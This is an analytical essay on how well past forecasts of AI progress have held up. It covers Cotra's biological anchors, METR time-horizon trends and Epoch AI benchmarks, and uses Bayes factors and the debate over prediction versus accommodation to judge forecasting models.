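Crox did the same with Davidson's full model, which originally predicted that the whole economy would be automated by about 2040. The new growth rates alone moved that date to late 2034. He also re-estimated how much of AI research 2024 systems could already automate. That change alone gave 2032, and both changes together gave late 2028. He then built three scenarios. The fastest keeps growth at its current rate, while the other two assume that it slows as training becomes more expensive. Their dates ranged from 2026 to about 2035,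 with an average of 2030.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the move to 2030 to Epoch AI's numbers, but those numbers account for only about six years of the change. The rest depends on Crox's estimate that systems such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, with a plausible range of 1% to 10%. Starting from that point on Davidson's curve, he reduced the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², a factor of 5,000.

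Crox had some evidence for this figure. The best AI systems of late 2024 scored about as well as human experts on a set of machine-learning research problems when both had around four hours. He also thought researchers earning $500,000 a year would pay at least $500 a month for AI tools, or roughly 1% of their salary. But neither of these measures the share of tasks that AI can automate, and Crox called the estimate hard to base on data.

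The exact percentage matters less than the distance from there to full automation. Lowering the percentage from 2.5% to 1% raises the requirement to only about 5 × 10³², an increase of less than a year's growth at the measured rate. Nobody has measured the distance to full automation either. Crox followed Davidson in assuming six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100%, and used eight in his slowest scenario.

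Some of Crox's scenarios included predictions for 2025. In the fastest one, AI can do every task by the end of 2026. AI companies' revenue would grow at least tenfold in 2025, and by about the end of that year AI would beat researchers on, or nearly max out, almost every older test of cognitive ability, including FrontierMath. According to the AI Digest survey, the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew 4.75-fold, and the best FrontierMath score was 40.7%. These results count against the fastest scenario. The revenue growth fits his central scenario, although the predicted range of three- to tenfold was easy to hit.

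### Are the dates wrong too?

Measurements show that Cotra and Davidson underestimated the growth of effective compute. Their dates for AGI can't be checked the same way, because people do not agree that AGI exists. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible and that even 2043 feels late, but this judgment is based on comparison with newer forecasts, which could be wrong.

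The forecast date could still be right if the model also underestimated how much compute AGI needs. In the worked example, growth of 3.6x a year leads to AGI in about 2042. If growth continued at 10.7x a year for the same 22 years, effective compute would rise by about 22 orders of magnitude, and the 2042 date would be right if AGI needed about 10⁴⁵ operations instead of 10³⁵. That requirement seems unlikely, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the same figure for Cotra's comparison with the whole of evolution, which she didn't rule out. Growth could also slow well before 2042, since companies can't multiply their spending by 2.6 every year for two decades.

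We can't yet say which biological comparison was best. Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience behind each piece of feedback in training, whereas newer measurements track the length of the tasks a finished system can complete. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* confuses the two when it argues that the shortest horizon is ruled out because AI has already moved past tasks of a few seconds. Language models learn largely by predicting the next word, so they get feedback almost immediately, yet they can now do tasks that take people hours. If anything, that suggests training with short horizons can produce more capable systems than Cotra feared. The post is more convincing when it argues that the highest and lowest comparisons roughly cancel out, so removing them hardly changes the final date.

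Cotra's definition of transformative AI makes it even harder to judge her forecast early. The AI would have to be capable of making the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year, about ten times the current rate, if people used it wherever it was profitable. Companies could announce AGI by a weaker definition long before AI could do that.

### The critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the method altogether. He saw no reason why how much computation the brain uses should indicate how much an AI system needs, and he expected new kinds of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. In an imagined debate reproduced in *Biological Anchors*, the model's defenders say that the method would also have pointed to around 2050 in earlier years, and he replies that it has never worked and never will.

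He also cited "Platt's law", the joke that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away. The forecasts described above fit it only loosely. Moravec's date was 22 years ahead, Kurzweil's 30, Legg's about 19, Cotra's 30 and Davidson's 20. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique was about assumptions Cotra had never made.

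So far Yudkowsky has been wrong about how progress would happen. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds no change large enough to make compute a useless measure, although reasoning models sped up progress when they arrived around 2024. It still credits him with expecting AI sooner than Cotra did, because he argued that either existing methods would succeed quickly or someone would invent better ones. His timing can't be judged until AGI arrives. If it comes early through the methods he doubted, he will have been right about the date, but only partly for the reasons he gave.

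The weakest input to Cotra's model was her figure for algorithmic progress. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that it rested on one paper about image classifiers and that she had spent little time on it, but he treated this as a side issue. His main criticism was that her elaborate model mostly restated one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper as it had under Moore's law. But her forecast of the price of compute was close.

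Another critique, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, argued that the model provided very little information because its estimates of the required compute spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude. That range matters less the faster compute grows. Crossing 20 orders of magnitude takes 36 years at 3.6x a year, but 19 years at 10.7x. Cotra underestimated growth, which made AGI look further away and its date less certain than the same requirements would imply today.

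Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defended the model as a way to set rough limits on the date. The growth errors do less damage to this more modest use, because faster growth makes a late date less likely without ruling out an early one. But Cotra also published probabilities, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* estimates that they gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as the typical forecaster now expects. If it does, the probabilities will look overconfident even if the limits hold.

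Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research made the most useful criticism. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he adapted Cotra's model and reached earlier dates. He says he collected his disagreements before he knew which way they would move the result. He correctly expected faster algorithmic progress, though he had two more years of data than Cotra to help him. In December 2023 he added that even his aggressive forecast had been too slow, and that his median was now 2030 or earlier.

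Hobbhahn also objected that Cotra used single values rather than ranges for important rates, such as the speed of algorithmic progress. In the worked example, a fixed gap of 12 orders of magnitude and a fixed growth rate of 3.6x rule out AGI before about 2042. Giving a 25% chance to growth of 10.7x would have put a 25% chance on AGI by 2032, and forecasters could have done this in 2020 without knowing which rate was right.

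## Would simply extending the trends have worked?

Trend extrapolation is simpler than the compute-based models because it continues a measured rate of change without explaining what causes it. Sarma and colleagues note that it worked reasonably well for Moore's Law but can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau, because it assumes continuity. It would have predicted 2025 AI benchmark results about as well as people did. But extrapolating the long-run trends would have predicted too little progress from 2024 onwards, when several measures of AI capability began to rise faster.

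### How a backtest works

A backtest of a trend has six steps:

1. choose the series of measurements, the type of curve and the measure of error before seeing which combination works best;
2. pick a cut-off date and hide everything after it;
3. fit the curve to the remaining data;
4. forecast the hidden values, giving a range as well as a single number;
5. record how far the forecast missed and whether the range contained the outcome;
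6. move the cut-off forward and repeat.

Researchers often summarise the misses as a root-mean-square error,

RMSE = √(average of (forecast − outcome)²).

Squaring makes large misses count for more, so one miss of 20 points weighs as much as four misses of 10.

Epoch AI followed these steps closely when it tested eight curves on four measures of capability, except that it compared single forecasts instead of checking ranges. It required at least four or five observations before the first forecast, so its earliest cut-offs fell between January 2024 and January 2025. It prepared the data in four ways, because companies now release systems more often, which can look like faster progress. It also dropped observations in turn to see whether a different curve would have performed best. Its main conclusions held up, but with so few observations, several curves often did nearly as well as the best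 one.

### Simple rules against people

The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters in the 2022 Persuasion Tournament did no better than a rule that continued the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The median of their forecasts did slightly better than the no-change rule, but no better than the trend rule.

The 38 resolved questions behind this result covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly, and a forecast of "no change" does well on both. For example, superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so a forecast close to zero would have beaten both groups.

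"No change" is a poor rule for forecasting AI benchmarks. The best score so far can't fall, so the forecast can never be too high. For MATH in 2022 it was far too low, as was the forecast from extending the line through the GPT-2 results. The tournament's overall result therefore gives little reason to prefer simple rules to people on questions about AI.

### Predicting benchmark scores

A better test is to look only at AI and decide which trend to continue. One candidate is training compute, but companies differ in how much capability they get from the same amount of it. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) compared about 100 public systems and found that a few underlying abilities accounted for their scores, while families of systems varied in how efficiently they turned compute into those abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals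 the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that training after the main run further complicates the relationship between compute and capability.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, backtested six methods on 38 systems and six benchmarks. Each method started from either training compute or release date. Some went straight to the benchmark score, while others first predicted a general measure of ability. One such measure was Elo, a rating based on which of two systems' answers people prefer. The other, called PC-1, summarises a system's scores on many benchmarks in one number. These were the typical errors (RMSE) for the leading systems, in percentage points:

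| Method | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the benchmark score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The release date worked best when combined with a general measure of ability. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that a release date reflects both better algorithms and more compute, whereas compute alone doesn't capture the algorithms. But their evidence is limited, because there are few leading systems and some test periods lasted only two months.

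In February 2025 they used the date and Elo to forecast three benchmarks for January 2026. We can now compare these forecasts with the AI Digest survey, whose respondents answered at about the same time and predicted the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Trend forecast | Survey median | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
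| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The trend came slightly closer than the survey on the first two benchmarks, and both made the same kind of error. On RE-Bench the trend was much worse, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the trend's data came from tests in which METR had made little effort to get the best performance out of each system. Such effort makes a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple setup and 62.2% with the best public one. They therefore published a second forecast of 54% for systems with a simple setup, which can't be tested against the record scores.

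Their central forecast was that AI would match the human expert score of 1 on RE-Bench in December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. AI reached that score by the end of 2025, about a year ahead of the central forecast but inside the range. Because the range spans almost eight years, this is only weak evidence for the method.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons provide a longer and more direct test. METR gives AI systems a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. For each system it then fits the curve

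chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the system's 50% time horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A 50% chance hides a lot of variation between tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third.

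In March 2025 METR reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, although *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) has since proposed a competing explanation. Continuing an exponential trend takes one line:

later horizon = earlier horizon × 2^(days between / doubling time).

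Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 346 days later. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the first a horizon of 60 minutes. With a doubling time of seven months, or 213 days, the forecast for February 2026 is

60 minutes × 2^(346 / 213) = 185 minutes,

or about 3.1 hours. A doubling time of four months gives about 7.2 hours. The measured horizon of Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The seven-month trend was therefore too low by a factor of nearly four. It would not have reached 12 hours until about March 2027, more than a year late.

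Measurement error probably doesn't explain a gap this large. METR's 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran from 32 to 106 minutes, so the seven-month forecast ranges from 1.6 to 5.4 hours. For recent systems the interval is often a factor of two in each direction, which for Opus 4.6 means roughly 6 to 24 hours, above the forecast's whole range.

Moving the cut-off forward gives more forecasts of the same result:

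| Starting system | Its horizon | Forecast with seven-month doubling | Forecast with four-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 60 minutes | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours |
| o3, April 2025 | 121 minutes | 5.3 hours | 10.8 hours |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 214 minutes | 6.4 hours | 10.1 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 320 minutes | 6.8 hours | 8.1 hours |

All eight forecasts are too low, but the choice of starting system makes a large difference. Starting two months later, with o3, raises the four-month forecast from 7.2 to 10.8 hours. Fitting a line through many systems, as METR does, reduces the influence of any one of them.

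### A test that changed along the way

The horizons above are only roughly comparable. In January 2026 METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and updating 53. It also moved to different software for running the tests. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 systems it had measured before. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower values at the start and higher ones at the end make the trend steeper:

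| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure for the whole period hardly changed, partly because METR kept the original values for the three oldest systems. Then in March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. The value for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, but the others in the table of forecasts do not.

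The change of tasks accounts for some of the forecasting error. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares seven systems that METR measured on both the original and revised tasks. A system with twice another's horizon on the original tasks typically had about 2.3 times its horizon on the revised ones. Adjusting the seven-month trend for this raises the forecast from 3.1 to 3.9 hours. Even the top of Costa's 95% range raises it to only 4.8 hours.

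Progress also seems to have sped up on the original tasks. The longest horizon went from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 289 for Opus 4.5 nine months later, whereas the old trend of doubling every seven months would have given 136. But the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this comparison alone couldn't have ruled out the old trend.

### How solid is the figure of 12 hours?

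The exact value for Opus 4.6 depends on choices that METR could reasonably have made differently. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the value fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from RE-Bench, which includes a task that Opus 4.5 had never completed and Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks. METR thinks the high scores are probably real and that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

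The four-month forecast from February 2025 was 7.2 hours, which was almost exactly right if we count only private tasks and much too low if we count all tasks. Nobody specified which tasks to count when making the forecast, and this choice matters as much as whether the doubling time is four months or about three.

Better results can also lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on short tasks, the fitted curve could drop more steeply, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

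Errors in the task lengths probably also inflate the longest horizons. METR roughly estimates that correcting them would lower the leading horizons by about 30%, though it can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A 60% reduction would still leave Opus 4.6 at 4.8 hours, above the 3.1 hours that the old trend implied. None of these corrections alone is enough to make the seven-month forecast accurate.

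Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 systems without assuming that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes people. They found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

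The exponential trend still seems to reflect a real rise in ability on these tasks, not just an easy stretch of them, even if the values in minutes are misleading in places. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted an estimate of each system's general ability instead of its horizon, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. The trend may not continue in the same way on longer tasks, because their difficulty may not keep rising with human time as it has so far.

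### The faster trend since 2024

Epoch AI's backtest uses four measures: METR's results, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), an index of mathematics benchmarks, and one based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The ECI combines many benchmarks into a single scale using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

Three of the four measures, all except WeirdML V2, rose faster after reasoning systems appeared. On those three, Epoch AI found a sudden jump when reasoning systems arrived, and found that these systems improved two to three times as fast as others. On the ECI, it estimates a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning systems.

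The three results support one another less than they seem to. The mathematics index uses FrontierMath, difficult problems from the MATH dataset and a set of practice problems for a competition, all of which are among the 59 benchmarks Epoch AI lists for the ECI. If companies focused on mathematics during these years, both indices would rise. METR's tasks are more independent, but most are about software, where computers can also check the answers.

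WeirdML V2 could be evidence that the speed-up was limited to such subjects. It gives systems only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained their systems for those conditions. But the speed-up may also have occurred on WeirdML V2 and been too hard to detect, since the series contains only about a year of data from before reasoning systems. This one exception is a reason not to assume that the speed-up was general, though it is based on too little data to show that it was narrow.

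Epoch AI has since changed how it calculates the ECI, which Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry rebuilt as a Bayesian model in November 2026. The new model produces a range of plausible values for each system's ability instead of a single best one. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, it gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between systems. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an outside project that follows Barry's approach, shows why a range is useful. Four of its ten runs settled on a different solution from the rest, which moved the dates at which AI passes various groups of people by anywhere from a few months to several years.

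Forecasts of the ECI made before November 2026 should be graded against the old version or recalculated with the new one. Otherwise, a change in the method could be mistaken for a change in AI.

### Could anyone have known that the trend would change?

Trend lines before September 2024 did not indicate the coming change, because a line fitted to older systems contains no information about a training method that companies haven't yet used. Someone who knew about unpublished work on reasoning might have expected the change, but they would have been forecasting technology rather than extrapolating a trend.

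The first signs appeared soon afterwards. On Epoch AI's scale, o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 and o1 scored 142.7 that December. At the old rate of 6 points a year, the score would have risen by only about 1.6, and the gap was larger than the uncertainty in either score. But two systems from the same company weren't enough to tell whether progress had jumped once and would return to the old rate, or would continue at a faster one.

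Nobody had these scores in 2024 either, because Epoch AI developed the index later. METR first published its own series in March 2025, six months after the first reasoning systems came out. A backtest that starts in 2023 therefore uses measures that no forecaster had at the time. It may also make the method look better than it is, since smooth trends attract attention and forecasters may have forgotten measures that showed no clear pattern.

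By March 2025 there was some evidence of a faster trend. *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that METR's first report mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, based on only six data points. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at those rates gives a time horizon of 4.8 to 13.8 hours for February 2026, a range that includes the measured 12 hours. A forecaster who had split their probability between this faster rate and the headline seven-month doubling time would have been much less surprised than one who used only the headline figure.

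Following the most recent points can also mislead forecasters. Six points can easily suggest a change that turns out to be noise. A faster trend can end, and its line, like that of the older trend, doesn't indicate when. The same post expects progress to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once the training behind reasoning systems already takes up a sizable share of compute spending and companies can no longer expand it so quickly.

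### Limits of the measurements

Even the right trend is hard to extrapolate once a benchmark saturates. A straight line will then rise above 100%, so forecasters use S-shaped curves that level off. But they have to choose the ceiling, which can be below 100% if some questions are flawed.

Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but METR's tasks limit how long a horizon it can measure. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of those and relies on estimates for the rest. When METR added a result for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

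Some trend forecasts are difficult to grade because METR's present tasks can't reliably distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, notes that when Opus 4.5 held the record, the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The author also made forecasts of software ability at that time and found them much too conservative about a month later. METR's tasks may show that the trend was too slow, but not by how much.

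A forecast can also be right about a measure that matters less than people assume. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six systems, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on its own real work. According to its summary, none met the standard it expects of employees. METR found similar exponential trends in several other subjects, but Nguyen and Fithian note that on video tasks METR found little connection between the time people need and whether AI succeeds. Extending the software trend to other jobs requires an additional assumption.

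The evidence also comes from few systems. Costa's audit covers 62 systems up to August 2026, and only seven have both a published estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. Which data are missing depends largely on whether the system was openly released. All 35 open systems have compute estimates but no horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed systems have no compute estimate, including every closed system from 2026. Nobody can reliably estimate from these data how much the horizon lengthens with additional compute.

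Costa also found that 52 of 71 measurements (73%) came from METR. This probably overstates the concentration somewhat, because the audit includes both a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of 26 systems, which would account for all 52. Counting each system once would lower METR's share to about 58%. The audit is a preprint by one author, who chose the systems and doesn't claim they represent the whole field.

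If METR's tasks happen to suit the way companies now train their systems, every new point on its chart will share that bias, at either percentage. Time horizons measured by a second organisation, using its own tasks and human timings, would be a much better check on the trend than another 20 results from METR.

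## How much should a correct forecast count in a model's favour?

The longest time horizon would have been 3.1 hours in February 2026 if it had doubled every seven months, or 7.2 hours if it had doubled every four months. METR measured 12 hours, which favours the faster rate, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strongly.

In its odds form, the rule is

odds after the result = odds before the result × Bayes factor.

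The odds compare two models, A and B. If A is three times as probable as B, they are 3 to 1. The Bayes factor is

Bayes factor = probability A gave to the result / probability B gave to the result.

Suppose model A gave a 40% chance to what happened and model B gave 10%, so the Bayes factor is 4. Someone who thought the two models equally likely should now favour A by 4 to 1, raising its probability from 50% to 80%. Someone who started at 20 to 1 against A should move to 5 to 1 against, or about 17%. They still disagree about how likely A is, but they can agree on how strongly the result supports it.

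Forecasters often use logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. A model's log score is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so lower is better. Dawid and Musio (2014) point out in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* that the logarithm of the Bayes factor is the difference between the two models' log scores. The log score has no upper limit, so a model that gave 0% to something that then happened gets an infinite score, which no later forecasts can offset.

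### Bold forecasts and vague ones

A model's probabilities for all possible results must add up to 100%, so it can make one result more likely only by making others less likely. A model that spreads its probability evenly avoids large errors but gains little when it is right. For example, two models might have forecast the June 2022 score on the MATH benchmark. The vague one gives 10% to each ten-point band between 0 and 100, while the bold one gives 64% to a score in the fifties and 4% to each of the other nine bands. The actual score of 50.3% favours the bold model by 6.4 to 1, whereas a score in any other band would have favoured the vague model by 2.5 to 1.

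According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), the philosopher Karl Popper thought that only "risky predictions" should count in a theory's favour, and that followers of Marx's theory of history and Freud's psychoanalysis could adjust those theories to explain any conceivable event. The claim that AI will advance quickly unless something gets in the way has the same weakness.

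How risky a prediction is depends on what rival models predicted. Almost every model predicted, as Kokotajlo did, that AI would have no detectable effect on economic growth by 2024, so his being right barely favours his model over the others (the Bayes factor is close to 1).

Some questions can provide strong evidence in only one direction. The 2022 Persuasion Tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If Bostrom does affirm it, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.1 to 1.

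The two trends in time horizons don't yet have a Bayes factor, because each gives only a single number, such as 7.2 hours, and a Bayes factor needs probabilities. The table therefore assumes a bell curve around each forecast, on a logarithmic scale, with about a two-in-three chance that the result falls within the stated factor of the central forecast.

| Two-in-three range around each forecast | Bayes factor for four-month over seven-month doubling |
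|---|---|
| Within a factor of 3 | About 2 |
| Within a factor of 2 | About 5 |
| Within a factor of 1.5 | About 120 |

The same two forecasts and the same result can therefore give weak or overwhelming evidence, depending on how confident the forecasters were. I would not trust the factor of 120, because METR's measurements of recent systems are uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction. A factor of about 5 is more reasonable.

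A Bayes factor also compares only the models chosen for it. METR had mentioned doubling every three months as a possibility, and that rate would have implied 13.8 hours, which is closer to the actual result than either of the other two models' forecasts.

### Four surprises or one?

The tournament's forecasts about AI came with probabilities, so we can calculate Bayes factors for them directly:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
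|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65. Someone who had trusted both groups equally would become more than 98% confident in the experts' view.

That calculation treats the outcomes as independent, which they weren't. The correct formula for several results is

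P(all four) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two) × P(fourth, given the first three).

After seeing the MATH result, a superforecaster would have considerably raised the 7.2% probability they gave the MMLU result, and an expert would have raised their 25%. If they had raised them to 60% and 80%, the MMLU result would have contributed a factor of 1.3 in the expert's favour instead of 3.5.

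In the extreme case, all four outcomes reflect one surprise, that language models improved faster than either group expected. If the Olympiad result could happen only in a world where the other three also happened, the chance of all four is the chance of the Olympiad result. The two groups put that at 8.6% and 2.3%, a factor of 3.7. Using one of the other outcomes to represent the shared surprise gives a factor between 2.2 and 3.5. The evidence then multiplies the odds by roughly 2 to 4, which raises a probability of 50% to between 67% and 80%.

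The truth is probably closer to this than to 65, since all four results depended on the same progress in language models.

### Why a group average is not a model

Even the range from 2 to 65 assumes that both groups thought the outcomes were linked to the same degree, and their published percentages don't show whether they did. If the experts thought the outcomes were independent, they gave all four together a chance of about 0.2%. If the superforecasters thought the outcomes were tightly linked, they gave all four a chance of 2.3%. If both assumptions hold, the results favour the superforecasters by more than 11 to 1, although the experts gave every single outcome a higher probability. If we swap the assumptions, the results favour the experts by almost 2,800 to 1.

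Neither case is plausible, but both fit the published figures. In *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, the statistician Philip Dawid distinguishes a probability model, which specifies how all the outcomes depend on one another, from a series of separate forecasts, such as daily weather reports. The tournament's figures are separate forecasts.

Pooling people's answers also hides their disagreements. If half of a group gives each of four outcomes a 40% chance and the other half gives each a 2% chance, the average is 21%, which nobody in the group believes. If each member treats the outcomes as independent, multiplying the averages gives a 0.19% chance of all four. Calculating each member's probability of all four and then averaging gives 1.28%, about 6.6 times as much.

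Which results to use also depends on what the two "models" are supposed to be. The four AI results are the right ones for judging whether AI progresses quickly, but all 38 resolved questions count when judging which group forecasts better. Across those 38, the Forecasting Research Institute found that only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate, which was not a significant difference.

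### Predicting results and fitting them afterwards

So far, the probabilities were set before the results were known. But most models of AI progress contain free parameters, numbers that their builders chose after seeing some of the data. These make it easier for a model to match what has already happened.

Consider a model that allows ten possible doubling times and treats them as equally likely. With the right one, it gives a 50% chance to what happened, and with each of the others it gives 2%. The probability that the whole model gave to the result is the average,

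(50% + 9 × 2%) / 10 = 6.8%.

Someone who builds the model afterwards can choose the right doubling time and report the 50% probability it gives to the outcome. Compared with a rival model that gave the outcome 10% in advance, this changes the Bayes factor from 0.68, slightly against the model, to 5 in its favour.

The proper calculation therefore penalises unnecessary parameters, and the penalty grows with the amount of data. Dawid and Musio give a formula for two models that both contain the true process. Under this formula, if the observations are independent, one unneeded parameter reduces the support for a model by a factor that roughly doubles each time the data quadruple.

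Free parameters can also lead to overfitting, which means matching the random errors in the data as well as the underlying pattern. A wiggly curve can pass through every past measurement and then miss the next one badly. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that fitting known data is a bad method only when nothing guards against this. One such guard is Akaike's criterion, which scores a model by

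log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version) − number of adjustable parameters.

With natural logarithms, an additional parameter improves the score only if it makes the data at least 2.7 times as probable.

Epoch AI's backtest judged each curve by its errors on later data. This protects against badly chosen slopes, but not against choosing a curve based on that later data, as happened with the separate line for reasoning systems. That line's good fit is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been if someone had proposed the line in 2023.

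### The problem of old evidence

Known facts also pose a problem for Bayes' rule. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that someone who knows a fact gives it a probability of 100%, so under the rule it can't change their confidence in any theory. Yet scientists treat known facts as evidence, such as the oddity in Mercury's orbit that Einstein's general theory of relativity explained. Astronomers had known about it long before, and Einstein hadn't used it to construct the theory.

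According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Colin Howson's solution is to use the probabilities one would have had without knowing the fact. In *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, Jefferys also rejects Glymour's conclusion and says Glymour's argument contains an elementary error. Howson's solution works well when a theory gives a definite probability, but it is harder to apply to a loosely stated view of AI. To count ChatGPT as evidence for such a view, someone has to estimate how likely ChatGPT was under that view before November 2022, and hindsight bias will tend to raise the estimate.

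Dawid's approach avoids much of this difficulty by scoring a model one forecast at a time, like a backtest with a moving cut-off. The forecaster can adjust the model's parameters after each result but can't use a result to forecast that same result, a rule Dawid calls "No peeping". The score depends only on the forecasts the model made, not on those it might have made if events had gone differently.

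This procedure also handles linked results. A model that gave the MATH result too low a probability can be updated on that result before it forecasts MMLU, so the procedure doesn't penalise the same mistake in full four times. It rightly penalises a model again if the model's forecasts aren't updated.

Cross-validation, a common alternative, hides part of the data and predicts it from the rest. *Prequential Analysis* notes that two observations can then each help to forecast the other. With AI data, a score from 2025 could help to "predict" one from 2023, even though no forecaster in 2023 could have known the later score.

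### Does it matter which came first?

Many philosophers and scientists have held that a fact supports a theory more strongly if it was discovered after the theory was proposed. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, calls this the predictivist thesis and names Leibniz and Huygens among its early supporters.

Maher uses a thought experiment to argue that predicting a result correctly should count for more than accounting for it afterwards. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, which form no obvious pattern, then lists the results and predicts heads for the next toss. Another person writes down the same 100 results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone would trust the second person's prediction for the last toss more. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person very probably has a reliable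 method, while the first has only copied known results.

Marc Lange, another philosopher, changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate between heads and tails. Both people now predict tails for the last toss, and we trust them about equally. The pattern gives us a reason to expect it to continue, no matter who noticed it or when. A steady exponential trend in time horizons is similar to the alternating tosses. A theory with separate explanations for ChatGPT, reasoning models and slow progress in robotics looks more like a copied list.

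John Maynard Keynes rejected predictivism, calling the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". In his view, people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have other reasons for believing it, and those reasons explain why it deserves more confidence. Howson gives the example of drawing many tickets from an urn and estimating the share of black ones from the draws. The data support the estimate very well, even though it is built entirely from them.

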